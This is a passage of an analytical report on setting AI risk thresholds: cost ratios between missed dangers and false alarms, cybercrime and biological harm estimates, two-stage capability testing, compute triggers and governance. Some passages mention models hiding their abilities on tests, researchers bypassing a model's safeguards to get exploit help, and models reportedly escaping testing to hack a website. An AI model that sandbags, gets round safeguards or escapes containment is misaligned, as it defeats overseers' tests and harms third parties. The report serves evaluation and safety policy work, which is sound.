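| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only approved customers can use it | $0.3 billion |
| Only the developer can use it | Under $0.01 billion |

On these figures, limiting a filtered model to approved customers would prevent another $39 billion of harm a year. A developer who thought the figures had a 10 percent chance of being right, and that there would be no added harm if they were wrong, should accept up to $3.9 billion a year in lost benefits to limit access this way.

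Anterola and colleagues warn against using the numbers that way. Nearly all the inputs except the $500 billion total and the test results are their own guesses, including how much each kind of release reduces the harm. The 60 percent success rate comes from 6 successes in 10 runs of AISI's simulated attack on a network with no active defenders. When they instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they got 8.4 percent. Using that figure would cut the $12 billion to $1.7 billion.

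By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm, mostly through phishing, fraud and other simple crimes. Only the remaining $18 billion of the total depends on the ability that the test measures, so $18 billion is a better starting point for estimating the cost of missing a model that has that ability.

Their firmest conclusion is that open online access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime. They chose $1 billion because California's AI safety law uses it to define a catastrophe, although the law refers to a single incident and their figure is a yearly total.

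### Too little data on biological attacks

When Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons, they could not produce a figure. They had surveys of victims and records of breaches for cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. The lack of attacks puts an upper limit on past risk, as Murray and colleagues point out, but we can't tell from it how much risk a new model would add.

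An attacker has to succeed at several stages, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at planning and a 1 percent chance at a later, practical stage. A model that makes planning certain only doubles the overall chance, but one that raises the chance at the practical stage to 10 percent multiplies it by ten. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well.

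Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers every stage, still has room for models to improve, and has been checked by several groups. Until one exists, a cost ratio for biological risk will depend mainly on expert judgment. For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a trigger based on the pace of progress instead of estimating harm. The pace would have to reach five times its earlier trend for at least three months.

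### Precautionary safeguards in 2025

Developers have had to decide without these figures. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule this out. In Anthropic's trials, plans written with the model's help had scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. Anterola and colleagues note that these trials were small and came without confidence intervals.

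OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 later that year. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, but treated the model as though it could. Both companies released their models with the stronger safeguards.

These decisions fit the cost rule, because the companies chose a response with a fairly small burden when they were unsure. But the decisions show only a minimum cost ratio. If OpenAI thought there was a 20 percent chance that GPT-5 was above the threshold, its decision would fit any ratio of 4 or more. If it thought the chance was 1 percent, the ratio would have to be at least 99. Outsiders can't tell how cautious a decision was unless the developer publishes its probability estimate.

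### How the frameworks handle doubt

The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing safety, and the July version keeps it there. The April version called for "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. A developer that can't make the argument should therefore treat the risk as real, but "significant" is open to wide interpretation.

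Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April. It wrote that many models already gave "significant help" to the actors described in its higher biological threshold, if the threshold was read literally. It concluded that the literal reading did not match the risk it was worried about, and that the model was below the threshold. That may well have been right, but it depended on Anthropic's judgment of the threshold's purpose, and applying the wording alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

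OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines its thresholds by what a model can do. When in doubt, the company has chosen caution, first with GPT-5 and then, in August 2026, over critical cyber capabilities. Google's thresholds for biological and cyber risk refer to added "expected harm at severe scale" in the September 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues quote. Applying that wording strictly would require a kind of estimate that nobody can yet make for biology. Google's alert thresholds address some of this uncertainty by starting a response early.

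Several frameworks also leave open what a developer will do when in doubt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve developers below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

A developer can also be cautious without a formal threshold. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026, so Mythos Preview's results triggered nothing under that policy in April. But AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company tightly limited access to Mythos because of fears about cyberattacks. This was stronger than the safeguards many formal thresholds require, although Anthropic had made no written commitment that outsiders could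 hold it to.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back only for a group of government-approved US organizations.

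The restriction affected far more people than it was aimed at. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the withdrawal as the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The direct loss was smaller than that figure suggests, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and most customers lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, which they had been using a few days earlier.

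Some of the damage will outlast the 19 days. Fortune (2026) reports that European businesses were unsettled to find that a foreign government could cut off AI systems they used every day, without warning or appeal. Anthropic later told investors that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and hurt its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

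Whether the government was right to act is disputed. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government's letter did not detail its concern. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. That decision would make sense whether the flaw had been serious and Anthropic had fixed it or the flaw had been minor all along.

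The filter was a much less disruptive response than the withdrawal, but it took about two weeks to develop, and it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. CyberScoop expects the filter to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems.

Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin than in any earlier launch. This applies the rule for weighing the two errors to single requests. If letting a harmful request through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with at least a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. Among requests with exactly that chance, it will block 999 harmless ones for each harmful one. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. This makes each false alarm less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold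 for blocking.

### Irreversible harm and very small probabilities

The main argument for a high cost ratio is that a developer can usually undo a false alarm but may not be able to undo a miss. Fable 5, for example, came back after 19 days. But a developer can't recall copies of a dangerous model's weights after publishing them, and nobody can recall a released pathogen. Other industries learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, which is a poor method if the first accident could be a global catastrophe.

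Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model would have found a flaw in a hospital's software before criminals did, releasing it a month late doesn't undo the harm to patients. Still, these losses are usually limited, whereas some of the harms feared from a dangerous model have no obvious limit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

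The cost rule gives strange results when extinction is a possible harm. Suppose a miss would kill all 8 billion people and a false alarm does as much harm as 1,000 deaths. The developer should then restrict a model if the chance that it is dangerous is at least 1 in 8 million. No test can show that a risk is lower than that. Even showing that a simple failure rate is that low would take about 24 million runs without a failure. The developer would have to restrict every model whatever the tests showed, so there would be no reason to run them.

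The same reasoning can justify releasing everything, because there is a tiny chance that a withheld model would have prevented a pandemic. When both sides can appeal to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, the answer depends on numbers that nobody can estimate.

Ignoring small probabilities altogether would be a mistake, though. Suppose a developer has an argument that the chance of danger is 0.01 percent, and is 99 percent confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the developer would put the chance at 5 percent. The overall chance is then about 0.06 percent, six times the figure in the argument, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Developers should therefore be suspicious of very low estimates.

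A reasonable compromise is to require more than a bare possibility of harm before responding with burdensome measures. This could mean identifying a specific way the model's abilities could lead to the harm and having test results that bear on some of the steps. Koessler and colleagues criticize companies for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and too seldom asking how likely that harm is, which they warn can make thresholds too strict. Safeguards that impose little burden need much less evidence to justify them.

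### Ignored alarms and lost benefits

When the cost ratio is high, most alarms are false. In the first table, only 8 percent are true at a ratio of 1,000. Staff who have seen a dozen false alarms may pay less attention to the next one, and managers may start looking for reasons to overrule it. If that happens, a trigger set to catch more dangerous models could end up catching fewer. It is unclear how much this happens at AI companies. The problem should be smaller where an alarm automatically starts a modest response, because nobody has to be persuaded to act.

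Users also react to false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Some may move to a model with weaker safeguards, in which case the stricter safeguards prevent less harm than the developer assumed.

The lost benefits are largest where the same skill is useful for both attack and defense. The $67.9 billion estimate leaves out what defenders could do with the model. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if better defenses offset half of the harm from simple crimes, and to $30.7 billion if they offset three quarters. These possible offsets weaken the case for keeping such a model from everyone and strengthen the case for giving approved defenders access first.

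### Who should set the ratio

Developers bear most of the cost of a false alarm but only part of the cost of a miss. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $100 million and prevent $8 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. If the developer would bear 5 percent of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguards would save it $400 million. They would then be worthwhile for the developer only if the model had at least a 25 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.25 percent for society as a whole. Legal penalties do little to close this gap. Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

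Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally define the acceptable risk, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives. Their incentives are still imperfect, because officials may expect more blame for a catastrophe they failed to prevent than for benefits that people never received. Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from the June withdrawal. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

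A regulator could set the cost ratio and leave the developer to estimate the probability of danger, since the developer knows its model best. But the developer would benefit from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. Splitting the estimates this way would make it hard for any one assessor to steer the overall result.

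## Testing in two stages: a sensitive trigger, then confirmation

A developer that greatly fears missing a dangerous model will set a low trigger, and most of its alarms will then be false. Testing in two stages removes many of these false alarms. Every model gets a cheap first test that misses very few dangerous ones, and only the models it flags get a slower, more expensive second test.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are dangerous. The first test has a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, and the second has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

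| | Dangerous cases (50) | Safe cases (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first test | 49 | 285 |
| Confirmed by the second test | 44 | 14 |
| Cleared by either test | 6 | 936 |

The second test cuts false alarms from 285 to about 14, and testers have to run it on only 334 cases. But misses rise from 1 to about 6, because the second test clears 5 of the 49 dangerous cases that the first one caught. The case that the first test missed never gets a second test, so it stays missed.

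If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the combined figures are:

combined sensitivity = first sensitivity × second sensitivity

combined false alarm rate = first false alarm rate × second false alarm rate

In this example, these come to 88 percent and 1.5 percent. The combined sensitivity can't be higher than that of the less sensitive test, so a very sensitive first test achieves little if the second one often clears dangerous cases. The confirming test therefore needs high sensitivity as well as the specificity to remove false alarms.

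Suppose the developer lowers the second test's cutoff, raising the test's sensitivity to 98 percent and lowering its specificity to 85 percent. The table counts each false alarm as one unit of harm and leaves out the cost of testing.

| Design | Misses | False alarms | Harm if a miss is 20 times as bad | Harm if a miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 1 | 285 | 305 | 385 |
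| With the original second test | 5.9 | 14 | 132 | 604 |
| With the more sensitive second test | 2.0 | 43 | 82 | 241 |

If a miss is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm, the original second test does more harm than good. A case that it clears still has a 1.8 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.15 percent for a case that never set off the first test. If a miss is 100 times as bad, a developer should keep the safeguards on any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, including one that the second test has cleared.

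### When both tests have the same blind spot

Multiplying the two sensitivities assumes that a dangerous case missed by one test is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Suppose that 10 of the 50 dangerous models hide their abilities on every test, and that the stated sensitivities apply only to the other 40. The first test flags 39 and the second confirms 35, so the developer misses about 15 dangerous models instead of 6.

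The usual check, in which a developer gives the second test to a random sample of the models that the first test cleared, would not reveal the problem. It would catch 90 percent of the dangerous models in the sample if the two tests' errors were independent. With the shared blind spot, it would catch none of the ten that hide their abilities, and the developer would conclude that the first test was working well.

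The second test also removes fewer false alarms when both tests share a cause of error. If both use questions that have leaked into training data, the same safe models may score misleadingly high on both. In the worst case, the first test has already flagged every safe model that the second would flag, and 48 false alarms remain instead of 14.

The second test should therefore be of a different kind from the first. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Leaked quiz questions would not inflate its results. The trial might still miss a dangerous capability if the model deliberately gave the novices bad advice, or if it would have helped them more with better tools.

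### Exams that retest borderline students

Some medical schools give their OSCE, the station-based clinical exam, in two stages. Strong students take only a short exam, and the rest come back for more stations. *Advancing the OSCE* (Pell, Fuller and colleagues, 2013) describes how Leeds introduced this for final-year students in 2011.

Leeds had previously given every student 18 to 20 stations, added one SEM to the pass mark, and waited several months to retest those who failed. Under the new design, every student took 16 stations in May and passed outright only if they scored at least two SEMs above the sum of the station cut scores. The rest took nine more stations in June, and the school judged them on all 25.

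| Result on the first 16 stations | Students | Passed in the end | Failed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two SEMs above the cut score | 197 | 197 | 0 |
| Between one and two SEMs above | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Less than one SEM above | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Nine students who would probably have failed under the old rule passed in time to start work as doctors that summer. One student failed who would probably have passed under the old rule. Pell and colleagues count that student as a false pass that the new design caught. That is plausible, but a competent student who did badly in June could have had the same result. Nobody retested the 197 students who passed outright, so the study can't show how many of them were unqualified.

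If candidates in the invented exam pass outright at 68, two SEMs above the required level of 60, we estimate that fewer than 1 in 1,000 candidates will be unqualified and pass this way. If the rest take a second, equivalent exam and pass when their two scores average at least 60, false passes fall from 28 to about 22 per 1,000, and false fails from 49 to about 33. Giving everyone both exams would hardly improve on this.

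One ordinary resit would leave 13 false fails and 47 false passes per 1,000. The Leeds design passes fewer unqualified people because it also retests those who only just passed, and it counts the results of both tests.

The saving depends on how many people need the second part. Leeds recalled 14 percent of its students, but the invented exam would recall 42 percent with a first mark of 68, because its candidates are closer to the pass mark. For a later version with 12 stations in each part, Pell and colleagues estimated that the annual cost would fall from £124,000 to about £95,000. They think the design is less useful for written tests that draw on an existing question bank, since adding questions for everyone is easy.

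The evidence beyond Leeds is limited. Most studies have only simulated the design with old results, according to *Sequential Objective Structured Clinical Examination based on item response theory in Iran*. For example, *Sequential testing in a high stakes OSCE*, by Currie, Sivasubramaniam and Cleland, used the records of 388 students at Aberdeen to compare screening exams of different lengths. The Medical Council of Canada did try a two-part licensing exam. Pell and colleagues report that it was cost-effective and measured ability acceptably, but that running it at several sites caused problems and that candidates and faculty disliked it.

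### Quick tests and fuller assessments at AI developers

As with an OSCE, some ways of testing an AI model take more resources than others. A developer can run thousands of automated questions overnight, while a trial with human novices takes weeks and a lot of expert time.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues were still quoting in July 2026, explicitly uses two stages. The company sets indicative thresholds in advance for its automated "scalable evaluations". A model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold, and "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, then provide more evidence. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose.

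Anthropic's October 2024 policy used preliminary assessments to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment. The company has since moved toward an overall argument about risk. Its quick biology tests have largely stopped being useful, which can happen to a fixed first stage. If every new model sets off the first test, the result depends entirely on the second.

### Training compute as the first trigger

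Lawmakers have chosen a different first test, the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the initial training on text and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

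Compute is useful as a first test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. California's definition covers developers who have only begun training. Compute also doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the measure stays accurate even if the model performs below its ability on capability tests.

Its sensitivity now looks poor. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

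The law may still cover Anthropic. Under the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the compute threshold. But some duties apply to particular models. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and a model trained with less compute would not count as one.

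The problem will probably get worse as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A model trained with that much compute would be well below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

Another weakness is that the rules for counting compute can be unclear. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that this creates loopholes that developers can exploit. They also want the rules to avoid discouraging safety work, which could happen if counting safety training pushed a model over the threshold.

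California's procedure for updating its definitions is slow. The Department of Technology must review them every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The delay could also matter outside California, since *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report, says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

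One remedy is to lower the compute threshold. This would cause more false alarms, but they do limited harm when the main consequence is testing a model and publishing the results. Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations in June, for developers that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a heavily funded company with few sales. Anthropic also suggested that governments might eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

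Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, is another possible trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on it. Unlike a count of operations, loss should reflect better training methods. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a lot in their dangerous skills.

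It would be safer to start a fuller assessment when *either* compute or a quick capability test gives cause for concern. Suppose a compute line catches 60 percent of dangerous models and a quick test catches 90 percent. If their errors are independent, at least one will catch 96 percent of dangerous models. If the compute line also flags 20 percent of safe models and the quick test flags 30 percent, at least one will flag 44 percent of safe models. That might be too many to withhold, but it could be an acceptable number to examine more closely.

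### Where to set the first trigger

A false alarm at the first stage usually leads only to a fuller assessment, so developers should set the first trigger lower than they would if they used a single test.

Take the earlier dangerous-skill test, with an SEM of 4, dangerous models at 60, safe ones at 50, and 5 percent of new models dangerous. A miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a fuller assessment costs a fifth as much as a false alarm. If the second test has a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, the best policy has three parts:

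| First score | Chance that the model is dangerous | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50.7 | Below 0.4% | Clear the model |
| 50.7 to 57.8 | 0.4% to 23% | Run the second test |
| Above 57.8 | Above 23% | Apply safeguards without waiting for confirmation |

With a single test, the best trigger is 52.3, which misses 3 percent of dangerous models and flags 28 percent of safe ones. A first trigger of 50.7 misses only 1 percent of dangerous models but flags 43 percent of safe ones. If the fuller assessment were more expensive, the range in which it is worth running would narrow at both ends.

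### Safeguards while the second test runs

In the example at the start of this section, a flagged case has a 15 percent chance of being dangerous. In the earlier calculation with a possible harm of $10 billion, safeguards were worthwhile once that chance reached 1.25 percent. The developer should therefore apply them as soon as the first test flags a case, and remove them only if the fuller assessment justifies it. Anthropic did something similar when it provisionally applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

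Publishing a model's weights calls for more caution because the developer can't take them back. Suppose the $2 billion in benefits lost by withholding the model covers a full year, so a month's delay costs about $170 million. If the second test takes a month and catches 90 percent of dangerous models, waiting for its result prevents an average of $1.3 billion in harm.

Developers need to have safeguards ready before an alarm, but they don't always. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. The filter that let Claude Fable 5 return took about two weeks to build, and a developer that starts only after an alarm has no safeguard to apply in the meantime.

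The testing itself also needs safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. California's law didn't cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent this kind of accident, so after a first alarm, a developer should tighten the isolation of its test systems before running the more demanding second test.

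### Who may dismiss an alarm

A manager who can dismiss a first alarm acts as an additional test, usually one whose sensitivity nobody has measured. If managers dismiss one in ten of the opening example's true alarms before the second test, misses rise from about 6 to about 10.

It therefore makes sense to let many people start a fuller assessment, since an unnecessary one does little harm. Only someone with no stake in the release should be able to cancel one, and they should have to give written reasons. Google's power to raise an alert threshold that a model has already reached would be less worrying under a rule like this.

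Few companies describe such a check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study scored written policies, so some companies may have better procedures than they publish.

Outside evaluators could make the final decision more independent, but a developer might choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's June proposal calls this "evaluator shopping." It suggests that a government agency rate evaluators on the quality of their reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to high-stakes cases.

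### How often to run the first test

A model can become more dangerous after a test, through further training or better tools, so the first trigger also has to allow for improvement before the next test. Suppose the capability threshold is 60 and a developer subtracts 5 marks for measurement error. If true scores rise by 2 marks a month, a developer who tests every three months must subtract another 6, which puts the trigger at 49. With monthly testing, the developer subtracts only another 2, and the trigger is 53.

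Testing more often gives more chances for a false alarm, but a higher trigger can still lower the overall chance of one. A safe model that stays at 48 would set off the quarterly test 40 percent of the time. Three monthly tests with the higher trigger and fresh tasks would flag it at least once only 28 percent of the time.

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared specify how often to test, according to Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Its June 2026 proposal for governments calls for a risk report at least every six months, and more often if progress speeds up. At 2 marks a month, a model could gain 12 marks between reports, more than the gap between the safe and dangerous models in these examples. Developers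 would need to run the cheap first test much more often, preferably during training as well as before each release.
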